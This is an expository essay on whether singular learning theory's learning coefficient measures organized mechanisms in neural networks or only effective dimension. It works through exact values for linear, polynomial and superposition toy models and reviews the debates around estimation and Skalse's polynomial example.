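# Does the learning coefficient of a neural network measure organized structure or only effective dimension?

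## What the learning coefficient is, and what measuring structure would require

The learning coefficient, written λ, is a number from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his students and collaborators developed from around 2000. It describes how fast good settings of a model become scarce as the standard for "good" rises. Since the early 2020s, a small group of mathematicians and AI researchers has applied it to neural networks, at first as a measure of complexity that improves on counting parameters, and later also to track what forms inside a network during training. The second use is disputed. A network that has learned a task may contain several distinct working parts, only one, or many memorized details, and it is not known whether λ reflects these differences or only the number of weights that matter.

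A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss measures how badly the network predicts the data at a given setting of the weights. One can picture it as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. Training moves the weights downhill, ideally until they reach a minimum, where no small step lowers the loss further.

In a regular statistical model, such as linear regression, the minimum is a single point and the loss rises in every direction from it. Neural networks are singular. From a minimum, the weights can usually move in some directions without changing the function the network computes. For example, a rectified linear unit passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, so doubling the weights that lead into it and halving those that lead out leaves the output unchanged. This freedom, whether exact or nearly exact,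 is called *degeneracy*. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet described the rescaling case as a boring one that comes with the architecture. The freedoms that interest him differ from one region of weight space to another, because qualitatively different ways of solving a task have different kinds of degeneracy.

### The volume law

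Choose a minimum and a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does V(ε). Watanabe discovered the general form of the shrinkage, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt to the neighbourhood of a single minimum:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

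The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is always a positive rational number. The constant c depends on how steeply the loss rises around the minimum. The *multiplicity* m is a positive whole number. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

An example with two weights, x and y, each between −1 and 1, illustrates the law. If the loss is x² + y², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x² alone, y has no effect on it, and the settings with loss below ε form a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = ½. When ε is 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the strip has an area of 0.04, more than a hundred times as much. Making the loss steeper, for example 100x² instead of x², makes the strip a tenth as wide at every ε, which changes c but not λ.

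The law can also be read in bits. Picking out a region that fills a fraction f of a larger one takes −log₂ f bits of information. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), at least when m = 1, so picking out the smaller region takes λ bits. Lau and colleagues describe the coefficient as the extra information needed to halve an error that is already small. This is one bit for the loss x² + y² and half a bit for x², because with x² only one of the two weights must be specified more precisely.

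A regular model with d weights has a loss that is quadratic in all of them and a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. If the loss is quadratic in r directions and flat in the rest, λ = r/2. In both cases 2λ is the number of directions that affect the loss, which is where the phrase *effective dimension* comes from. But some directions are neither quadratic nor flat. A weight along which the loss rises only as x⁴ adds ¼ to λ. The table lists a few losses in the same two weights, along with the rank of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), which is the number of directions in which the loss curves quadratically.

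| Loss | Settings with loss below ε | λ | m | Hessian rank at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | disc, area πε | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x² | strip, area 4√ε | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| (x + y)² | slanted strip, area about 4√ε | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| x²y² | cross, area about 2√ε · log(1/ε) | ½ | 2 | 0 |
| x⁴ | wider strip, area 4ε^(1/4) | ¼ | 1 | 0 |

The losses x², (x + y)² and x²y² have the same λ for different reasons. In x², one weight has no effect. In (x + y)², which *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses to explain the coefficient, both weights affect the output, but a change in one can cancel a change in the other. In x²y², the loss is zero when either weight is zero, so the settings with zero loss form two lines that cross. The crossing changes m, which is the only difference between the three volume laws apart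 from c.

### Free energy

Bayesian statistics is where λ has its firmest theoretical standing. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a spread of belief over all weight settings, and reweights it by how well each setting predicts n observed examples. The result is the posterior. For a region of weight space, add up the prior multiplied by e^(−nL), where L is the average loss per example. The negative logarithm of that sum is the region's *free energy*, and a low free energy means a high posterior probability. Around a minimum with loss L it grows with the number of examples as

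free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

with a smaller correction of −(m−1) log log n.

The second term follows from the volume law. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute little, because the exponential suppresses them. The rest fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1. The negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n.

If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ is therefore more probable, to leading order. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 2 in λ multiplies the odds in its favour by about a hundred million. When the losses differ, which solution is more probable depends on the number of examples, n. Suppose one solution has a loss higher by 0.001 and a λ lower by 10. This simpler, less accurate solution is more probable under the formula until n reaches roughly 117,000, where 0.001n overtakes 10 log n. *You Are What You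 Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) warns that, because of this trade-off, training might settle on a simple solution that the model's designers did not intend, even though a better and more complicated one exists.

The coefficient takes its name from a related result, in which the error of Bayesian prediction exceeds its lowest possible value by about λ/n. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) also proves an upper bound on code length in which λ multiplies log n. All of these results concern Bayesian learning with many examples. Engineers instead train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps to reduce the loss on random batches of data, and no theorem guarantees that this procedure ends up where the posterior concentrates. Some empirical evidence supports the hypothesis that real training favors low λ.

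### The local coefficient and its estimate

A network's loss landscape has many minima, which can differ in shape. The *local learning coefficient*, or LLC, is the exponent of the volume law inside a ball around one trained setting of the weights, w*, where the ball is small enough that nothing in it has a lower loss than w*. Watanabe's original coefficient is the special case in which w* is a global minimum and the ball covers the whole space. On AXRP, Murfet described a network with ten weights whose loss looks like a sum of ten squares near its best minimum, where the LLC is 5, and like a sum of eight squares near a slightly worse one, where the LLC is 4.

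The LLC stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates, so two descriptions of the same model have the same LLC. It does change with the data, because the loss depends on the data. A *refined* LLC varies only one component's weights or uses the loss on a chosen dataset.

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues proposed an estimate from random moves around the trained weights:

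estimated LLC = nβ · [E(L(w)) − L(w*)]

Here L is the loss on the n training examples, and E is an average over settings w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics draws these samples by taking ordinary gradient steps and adding random noise to each. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in the loss when the weights are randomly perturbed around w*.

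Two settings control the sampling. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the draws avoid high loss, so a larger β keeps them closer to the bottom of the valley. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n, because there the average loss matches the free energy to leading order. The localization strength γ sets how strongly each draw is pulled back towards w*. Without this pull, the sampler could move into another valley, and the estimate would describe that valley instead.

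A single direction shows why an average rise in loss should count dimensions at all. Let the loss along it be ½μx², where μ is the curvature. The draws are then Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), and the direction contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. Ji and colleagues give the same expression summed over all directions. If the curvature is far above γ/(nβ), the contribution is close to ½, just as λ requires, and if it is far below, the contribution is close to zero. With n = 10,000 and γ = 100, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.46 and one of curvature 0.001 contributes 0.005. Curvature 0.1 contributes 0.26. So the estimate counts directions with a soft threshold, and the experimenter's choices of n, β and γ decide where the threshold lies.

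This matters more as models grow. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found that the usual localization lets the draws move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. When the localization was strong enough to prevent this, the draws reflected only the localization, not the loss.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) add in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that the method assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, although researchers typically apply it in the middle of training. They also note that the true value is unknown for transformers, the architecture behind language models. They trust which of two estimates is larger more than the values themselves. Murfet likewise told AXRP that the absolute values for language models are most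 likely wrong and that he has more confidence in changes in them. The estimates are close to the true values for deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients mathematicians have worked out.

### Two readings

On the first reading, λ measures only effective dimension. Liam Carroll's *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* states this thesis in its title (RLCT, for real log canonical threshold, is the name for λ in algebraic geometry). Carroll begins with the easy case, a loss that is quadratic in some weights and flat in the others, where one could discard the flat weights and count the rest. This method would wrongly give the model zero dimensions when the Hessian vanishes at the minimum but the loss is not flat, as with x⁴ above. Carroll therefore defines dimension by how the volume scales, accepts fractional values, and notes that λ never exceeds d/2.

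Much of the technical literature uses the same language. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), which studies jumps in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, uses 2λ as the local effective dimension. Ji and colleagues define the LLC as the effective number of parameter directions that the data determine. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it a measure of effective local complexity in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A recent theorem also supports this reading. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) proved that the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum is at most 2λ, so a low coefficient guarantees that few directions curve quadratically.

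Effective dimension is a total that doesn't depend on how its parts are grouped. When a loss is a sum of terms in separate sets of weights, the terms' learning coefficients add. Three independent mechanisms that each constrain 40 directions give λ = 60, and so does one mechanism that constrains 120.

The second reading treats λ as a sign of internal structure. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start from a hypothesis called structural Bayesianism, which holds that the shape of the posterior near the trained weights encodes how the network computes as well as how well it predicts. Some changes to the weights don't affect the output, and others can be offset by coordinated changes elsewhere. Wang and Murfet take these freedoms to reflect trade-offs among the parts of the underlying algorithm. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) had put the idea more boldly, saying that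 the posterior can in many cases "see" the internal structure of an algorithm. Carroll also quotes Watanabe as saying that in singular models the knowledge to be discovered corresponds to singularities.

The two camps overlap. Wang and Murfet introduce λ as a measure of effective dimensionality, then list its estimate among several "structural coordinates" computed from the posterior. The list also includes the susceptibility, which measures how a posterior average for a component responds to a slight shift in the data. The hypothesis about the posterior could therefore be right even if λ, a single number computed from it, omits most of the structure. For example, λ is ½ for both of the losses x² and (x + y)², but their valleys run in different directions, and the slant of the second is part of the geometry and reflects a relation between the two weights.

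Researchers who use the coefficient to study structure have been fairly careful on this point. Wang and colleagues wrote that it is not obvious in advance how an attention head's complexity, as measured by the refined LLC, should relate to its function. Hoogland and colleagues, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), described their theoretical arguments linking structure to degeneracy as suggestive and, for now, a source of intuition. Ji and colleagues noted that measurements from singular learning theory alone cannot identify which computation a change in geometry reflects.

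In a discussion under Dmitry Vaintrob's post *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reader questioned his inclusion of "pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT" (singular learning theory) among the field's achievements. The reader thought this overstated and asked for the best evidence that the LLC rises with the complexity of the algorithm a model implements. The reader also asked whether anyone understood a model's circuitry well enough to assign it a complexity.

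The respondent argued that free energy is in some sense the definition of an algorithm's complexity in machine learning, so the remaining issue is whether sampling estimates it properly, and cited tests on large models. They granted that a more interesting question may be whether this inherent complexity agrees with the complexity people find when they interpret a program. They gave one example, a study of modular addition (clock arithmetic) in which the LLC captured the known complexity of both memorizing and generalizing solutions "with very good precision". Another commenter objected that the large models in the cited tests were all deep linear networks, that results for nonlinear networks looked promising but not robust, and that the link between free energy and actual training was still unclear.

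If complexity means free energy, then λ tracks complexity by definition, so the first part of the reply provides no evidence about mechanisms. The second part is an empirical claim, and testing it requires models whose mechanisms researchers have established without using λ.

### Organized structure, and four questions

Effective dimension is a kind of complexity, so the dispute depends on what "organized" means. *Science and Complexity* (Weaver, 1948) distinguishes disorganized from organized complexity. In disorganized complexity, a great many variables behave erratically, like millions of balls on a billiard table, and averages such as the number of impacts per second describe the whole well. In organized complexity, a sizable number of factors are interrelated into a whole, as in a living creature or the forces that set the price of wheat, and averages leave out the important features.

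Organized structure in a network means distinct mechanisms and the relations between them. A *mechanism* is a part of the computation that does a describable job and that researchers have identified by evidence other than λ. For example, they may have switched a component off to see how much the loss rises (ablation) or done a Fourier analysis of the weights. A *circuit* is a mechanism made of several components that work together. Once a network's mechanisms are known in this way, four questions help to show what its learning coefficient measures.

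A useful measure of structure should change when the number of mechanisms in a network changes. If the learning coefficient does so, that is limited evidence that it measures structure, because each additional mechanism normally constrains more weights and so also raises the effective dimension.

If the learning coefficient measures structure, it should differ between networks that reach equal loss through different kinds of mechanism. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that two networks can perform equally well on the training data yet compute their answers in essentially different ways. Comparing networks at equal loss rules out the explanation that one has merely learned more, but not other explanations. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most of the training losses fell to nearly zero, but the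 estimated LLC was lower, and test accuracy higher, under the settings that regularize more strongly. So the coefficient can distinguish networks that the training loss does not. Since nobody identified the mechanisms in those networks, the result doesn't show whether the mechanisms differed in kind or only in size.

In the small examples, adding only redundancy leaves the learning coefficient λ unchanged. Replacing x² with (x + y)² adds a redundant weight, and λ remains ½. A real network might behave differently. If a wider network spreads the same computation over more weights, and the data determine each of them, λ will rise although the network does nothing new.

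A measure of organized structure should score an unorganized control, such as a memorized random table, near the bottom of its scale. Suppose a model stores 1,000 unrelated numbers, each in its own weight, and the loss is quadratic in every weight. The model has no parts that work together and no rule to discover, but its λ is 500. A measure of effective dimension must score this table near the top, because no entry helps specify another.

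## Linear and polynomial models whose coefficients are known exactly

Comparing the learning coefficient with a count of mechanisms requires a model in which both numbers are known exactly. Linear networks come closest. They multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no other operation in between, so the product of the matrices contains everything the network has learned. Mathematicians have also derived their learning coefficients by algebra instead of estimating them by sampling. Such derivations are rare, and *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) describes a broadly applicable method for singular models as elusive. It lists the two-layer linear network among the specific models with exact values.

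### One input and one output

The smallest two-layer linear network computes y = abx, where x is the input and a and b are the weights. If the target is y = tx for a fixed number t, the loss is proportional to (ab − t)².

If t = 0, the loss is a²b², the cross-shaped example from the table in the previous section. Its coefficient is λ = ½, with multiplicity m = 2 at the origin, where the two lines of zero loss meet. If t is not zero, the loss is zero only on the hyperbola ab = t, which is a smooth curve. From any point on the curve, the loss rises quadratically across it and stays at zero along it, so λ is again ½, but m = 1.

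With both weights between −1 and 1 and t between 0 and 1, the settings with (ab − t)² below ε fill an area of about 4 log(1/t) · √ε. The factor log(1/t) grows without limit as t approaches zero, and at t = 0 a factor of log(1/ε) replaces it, which accounts for the difference in m. When ε is 0.0001, the area is about 0.03 for t = ½ and about 0.22 for t = 0.

λ is the same for a network with t = 0, which has nothing to learn, and a network with t = ½, which has learned one thing. The multiplicity distinguishes them, but only weakly. With n = 10,000 examples, it lowers the free energy of the t = 0 network by log log n, or about 2.2, whereas a difference of ½ in λ would change it by about 4.6.

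The multiplicity m also affects the sampled estimate. At t = 0 and n = 10,000, perfect sampling over the whole square at the recommended temperature would give about 0.39 instead of 0.5. Someone who saw a lower estimate at t = 0 than at t = ½ could therefore mistake a difference in m for a difference in λ.

The tie between zero and nonzero targets depends on how the weights enter the model. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, considers y = b·aʳ·xʳ, where r is a whole number of at least 2. Like y = abx, this model can compute only multiples of one fixed function, but its λ is 1/(2r) when the target is zero and ½ when it is not. For r = 2, the coefficient is therefore twice as large for a nonzero target (½) as for a zero target (¼).

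### Counting patterns in a wider linear network

A linear network with several inputs and outputs can learn more than one pattern. It multiplies its input by a matrix, and any matrix splits into independent patterns that each map one direction in the input to one direction in the output. The number of patterns is the *rank* of the matrix. These patterns are mechanisms only in a weak sense, but standard matrix algebra finds them without using λ.

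In 2005, Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe derived λ for two-layer linear networks of every size and rank. Aoyagi later extended the result to any number of layers, and her paper *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) restates the formula and adds bias terms. The formula applies when the network can match the target exactly. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) explains that this means the target is linear and its rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer.

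The formula is simplest without bias terms and with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs. For a target of rank r,

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + 3(d − r)²/8, plus ⅛ if d − r is odd.

The multiplicity is 2 if d − r is odd and 1 if it is even.

The first term counts dimensions. A d×d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) free values, and each contributes ½. The rest of the formula is the coefficient of a smaller network, with layers of width d − r, whose target is zero. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) quotes the same value for a square network with a zero target. So λ is the sum of a part for the patterns the network has learned and a part for its unused capacity, which must contribute nothing to the output.

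For a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, which has 32 weights, the values are as follows.

| Patterns learned (rank) | Part from the patterns | Part from unused capacity | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The coefficient never falls as the number of patterns grows, which is the most basic requirement for a measure of structure. But it rises unevenly, by 1, ½, ½ and 0 as the rank goes from 0 to 4. Ranks 3 and 4 have the same λ for the same reason that the two cases of y = abx did. Once the network has learned three patterns, the unused part is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, and its λ is ½ whether or not there is a fourth pattern to learn. In a square two-layer network of any width, the last pattern adds nothing to λ.

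Most of the coefficient is also present when the network has learned no patterns. In a network of width 100, λ is 3,750 for a target of zero and 5,000 for a target of full rank. The first pattern adds 25, the fifty-first adds 12.5, and the hundredth adds nothing. A reader who knows the width and the rule can calculate the rank from λ, except that ranks 99 and 100 give the same value, but λ alone gives little idea of how many patterns there are.

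The number of patterns is the only thing about them that affects λ. A target of rank 2 has the same coefficient whether its two patterns are equally strong or one is a thousand times weaker than the other, and whether each pattern involves a single input or mixes all four. A measure of effective dimension should behave this way. The increase in λ with rank follows from counting free values, so it provides no separate evidence that λ detects organization.

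### The same function in other networks

Widening a linear network raises λ, up to a limit, even when the network does nothing new. With four inputs, four outputs and a target that has a single pattern, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 3.5 for one hidden unit, which is all the task requires. λ is 5, 6, 7 and 7.5 for two, three, four and five hidden units, and 8 for six or more. The number of patterns stays at one, and the increase comes from the spare units, whose combined effect on the output must be zero.

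Extra depth can lower the learning coefficient λ. For a target of zero with four inputs and four outputs, and every hidden layer four units wide, λ is 8 with one layer of weights, 6 with two, 5.5 with three and 5 with four or more. For a target of full rank, λ is 8 at every depth. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, computed the exact coefficients of randomly drawn linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths between 100 and 2,000. The coefficient fell as the networks became deeper, even though the number of weights rose.

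The effect of depth can be much stronger in *polynomial networks*, whose units raise their input to a fixed power. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, developed an algorithm that computes λ exactly for many models with two weights. They applied it to networks that use the same 2×2 matrix in every layer, with entries that depend on the two weights. When both weights are zero, the network outputs zero at any depth. If the units square their input, λ at that point is ¾ with one layer, ¼ with two and 3/124 with five. The function is the same in every case, but λ falls by a factor of 31 from one layer to five. According to Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, this happens because repeating the weights makes the loss flatter at zero.

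Even within one network, the coefficient can depend on which weight setting implements the function. The table above lists global coefficients. Lau and colleagues note that the global coefficient is the smallest of the local coefficients (LLCs) among all the weight settings with the lowest loss. They did not expect these local values to differ much in linear networks, but said they could not be certain.

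A short calculation shows that they can differ. Suppose the 4×4×4 network outputs zero because its second matrix is zero, while its first matrix has full rank. Any change to the second matrix then changes the output, so the loss is quadratic in all 16 of its weights, and the LLC is 8. Now suppose both matrices have rank 2, and the first sends every input into directions that the second maps to zero. The output is still zero, but only 12 directions affect the loss, so the LLC is 6. These are the highest and lowest values in the table, so a network that has learned nothing can have the same LLC as one that has learned four patterns. The difference between 6 and 8 gives some information about how the layers fit together, but an observer can't tell from the LLC alone whether it reflects that or the number of patterns.

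Graziani found a related limit in polynomial networks. Some functions have several implementations that the network's symmetries, such as rescaling, do not connect. At such a function, the set of all functions the network can compute may cross itself. Graziani proved that this crossing alone does not change λ or m. In one example, three separate families of weights compute the same function, and the network has 8 dimensions once its symmetries are removed. The coefficient is 4 with multiplicity 1, the same as for an ordinary function of that network, because λ comes from the loss around individual weight settings, which the other families do not affect. The coefficient does fall if some change to the weights, other than a symmetry, has no first-order effect on the function.

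### How well sampling recovers the known values

Exact coefficients can also be used to test the sampled estimate. Furman and Lau generated linear networks of widely varying sizes, up to about 100 million weights. They chose the number of layers and their widths at random, filled the matrices with random numbers, and reduced about half of the matrices to a random lower rank. They created training data from each network and estimated the LLC at the weights that generated it. The estimates agreed closely with Aoyagi's values across the range of sizes. The estimates still agreed when Furman and Lau first trained a network by gradient descent and measured the LLC where training ended.

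Two more checks used networks with rectified linear units, for which no exact values are available. In the first, with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units, the estimate from random batches of data almost matched the estimate from a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. In the second, Furman and Lau scaled one layer up and the next down by the same factor, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The estimate stayed constant as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, as long as they adjusted the sampler's step sizes to match.

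As Furman and Lau acknowledge, Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, while their estimate is of the local coefficient (LLC) at one particular setting of the weights. They expected the two to be close. But in the 4×4×4 network, if one matrix has full rank and the other has rank 1, the LLC is 8, while the global coefficient for a target of rank 1 is 7. The experiment could produce such combinations, since it reduced the rank of some matrices and not others. Some of the mismatch between the estimates and the formula may therefore reflect a real difference between the local and global coefficients rather than sampling error.

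Furman and Lau also followed linear networks through training. From small starting weights, such networks learn their patterns in stages. The loss stays level, then drops as the rank of the product increases. A modified version of the estimate rose each time the loss dropped. In this case, the estimated LLC follows the number of patterns the network has learned, although Furman and Lau point out that the loss already shows these transitions.

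*From Global to Local* (2025) adopts linear networks as a standard benchmark for samplers of this kind. No theorem guarantees that the samplers converge in neural networks, and good predictions don't show that the draws reproduce the shape of the loss landscape. Recovering a known LLC tests more directly whether they do.

The estimate does much worse on the polynomial networks of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, which are a harder test. The table gives the results for units that square their input.

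| Layers | Exact λ | Sampled estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The estimates were also too low for units that take the third or fourth power, and the sampler became numerically unstable in the largest models. The estimates in this table rank the networks correctly, which is the property researchers rely on most, but the ranking is wrong elsewhere in the same experiment. With two layers, the exact coefficient is higher for third powers (0.188) than for fourth powers (0.150), but the estimate is lower (0.081 versus 0.093).

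Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same sampler settings for every model and note that such estimates are sensitive to the settings, but Furman and Lau tuned theirs to each range of model sizes. Furman and Lau warn that taking steps that are too small or too few produces estimates that are too low, and they recommend sampling until the loss has stopped rising. Better tuning would probably narrow the gap. The models are also difficult because the loss of the deeper networks is extremely flat at zero weights, and the estimator's soft threshold gives very flat directions too little weight. The success on linear networks is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but it doesn't establish that untuned estimates are accurate, or even in the right order, for networks with a different kind of degeneracy.

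### Skalse's polynomials

Joar Skalse has used the dependence on parameterization to argue that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalize, or do well on data they were not trained on. In the explanation he disputed, the posterior concentrates on solutions with low λ, and these solutions are simple functions, which tend to generalize. Skalse accepted the first step, which is a theorem, but argued that the second does not follow from the theory.

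His example is a model with 15 weights that computes a polynomial:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The only training example is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and the constant 1 is intuitively the simplest. But the polynomial's constant term is the product of five weights, while the coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight. Skalse reasoned that if f(x) = x⁴, the longer products are all zero and their weights are mostly free to vary, whereas the weights have less freedom if f(x) = 1. So x⁴ would have the lowest λ, and the model would be biased toward a complicated function over a simple one.

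The example doesn't quite work as stated. With a single training example at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five products, and changing θ₁ always changes that sum, so every solution has λ = ½. If the inputs vary instead and the target is one of the five functions, each product contributes ½ to λ whether or not its target is zero, for the same reason as in y = abx, so λ is 5/2 for every target. Only the multiplicity differs, with 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant 1. This favors x⁴, as Skalse intended, but only through the weak log log n term.

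A small change repairs the argument. If the five products are replaced by the powers θ₁, θ₂², θ₃³, θ₄⁴ and θ₅⁵, λ is about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant 1. Furman and Lau give an even simpler case, with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as one that returns its input unchanged, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where the loss is quadratic in w and λ = ½. It computes the lookup table at w = 0, where the loss rises only as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. The unorganized function's coefficient is one eighth of the simple function's, purely because of how w enters the formula.

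Daniel Murfet replied to Skalse that he was not sure which of the polynomials had the lower coefficient, but he agreed that some model would behave as Skalse described. He did not think this contradicted the theory, because λ was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in itself. Notions like Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function, do that. The LLC measures how much information it takes to refine nearly correct weights within a particular model. Refinement could take more information near a simple function than near a complicated one.

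Murfet also thought the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more weights than it seems to need can generalize at all, but he said it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data. He accepted that introductory writing on the subject had led some readers to think otherwise, and said the theory's present value lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

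Dmitry Vaintrob also thought that Skalse had conflated two notions of complexity. The theory makes predictions relative to a given loss landscape, and Vaintrob argued that these are substantial even if they don't match an outside standard of simplicity. He compared them to the rule that light takes the locally fastest path through a material, which is informative even though the fastest path need not be the simplest. He was more concerned about the difference between Bayesian sampling and actual training. He thought this difference was needed to explain why networks that can find a general solution sometimes memorize instead.

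Another participant objected that the polynomial model is unusual because its weights have the same kinds of freedom everywhere. In a neural network, the freedom often depends on the function the network computes. For example, a small network of rectified linear units computes a line with several bends. If two neighboring segments have the same slope, the bend between them disappears, and the weights that set its position can vary without changing the function. In this case, a simpler function leaves the weights more freedom and so has a lower λ.

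Skalse agreed that his example was artificial, and said that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. He argued that this is an additional fact about how neural networks map weights to functions, which the theorems about λ do not establish. He told Murfet that they did not seem to disagree on any technical point, and that Murfet's own account of what the theory leaves unexplained was almost exactly this criticism. Skalse still thought that studying how weights map to functions was the more promising way to explain generalization.

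λ depends on the model that implements a function as well as on the function itself, and linear networks show that this matters in practice as well as in contrived examples. With four inputs and four outputs, a network with six hidden units that has learned one pattern has λ = 8, the same as a network with four hidden units that has learned four. Comparisons of structure therefore need to hold the architecture fixed, and any claim that a lower λ means a simpler mechanism needs evidence from that architecture. Furman and Lau suggest that λ might be largely independent of the model within some broad class of neural networks, but only as a direction for future work.

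## The toy model of superposition: counting represented features

A linear network with two hidden units can learn at most two features, or properties of the input. If its outputs pass through rectified linear units, it can learn more, because these units block some of the interference between features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a small model to study this effect, called *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The model is a good test for the learning coefficient because its weights show directly which features it has learned, and because some of its coefficients have exact values.

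Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived those values, mainly for six features and two hidden units. In each input, one of the six features, chosen at random, takes a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The network has to squeeze the six numbers into two and then reconstruct them. It computes

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

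where x is the input and ReLU stands for the rectified linear units. The matrix W has one column of two numbers for each feature, which one can draw as an arrow in the plane. The vector b has one bias for each output. When feature i has the value μ, output j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ), so features interfere when their arrows point in similar directions. The loss is the average squared error, summed over the six outputs.

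The network represents a feature if that feature's arrow has nonzero length. If the length is zero, the feature has no effect on the hidden units. Counting the arrows with nonzero length therefore gives the number of represented features without using the learning coefficient λ.

### Polygons

In the solutions with the lowest loss, the arrows of the represented features form a regular polygon. In the pentagon, five features have arrows of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28, and the sixth feature has no arrow. If a represented feature has the value 1, its own output is 1.09, its two neighbors' outputs are 0.14, and the other outputs are zero. If the value is below about two thirds, the negative biases make the neighbors' outputs zero too.

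The hexagon represents all six features. Its arrows are closer together than the pentagon's, so it needs larger negative biases (−0.62) and longer arrows (1.32). Interference at full value rises from 0.14 to 0.25, and the average error on each of the five original features is about three times as large as in the pentagon. The hexagon's total loss is still lower because the sixth feature, which the pentagon ignores, accounts for about 81% of the pentagon's loss.

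The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, which makes 18 parameters. Rotating all the arrows together does not change the output, so at most 17 directions can affect the loss. At the hexagon, the loss is quadratic in all 17, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

At the pentagon, the sixth output is always zero because its bias is negative. That bias can take any negative value, and the two weights that form the sixth arrow can change slightly in any direction without switching on an output. Changing these three parameters or rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, so 14 of the 18 directions affect the loss and λ = 7. Representing the sixth feature fixes the three parameters, which adds 3/2 to λ.

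Chen and colleagues call these polygon solutions *minimally singular*, meaning that the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest. For a polygon with k represented features, where k is between 5 and 8, the learning coefficient is λ = (3k − 1)/2. This gives 10 for a heptagon and 11.5 for an octagon when the data contain enough features. The −1 comes from the shared rotation and is the only part of the formula that reflects any relation between the features.

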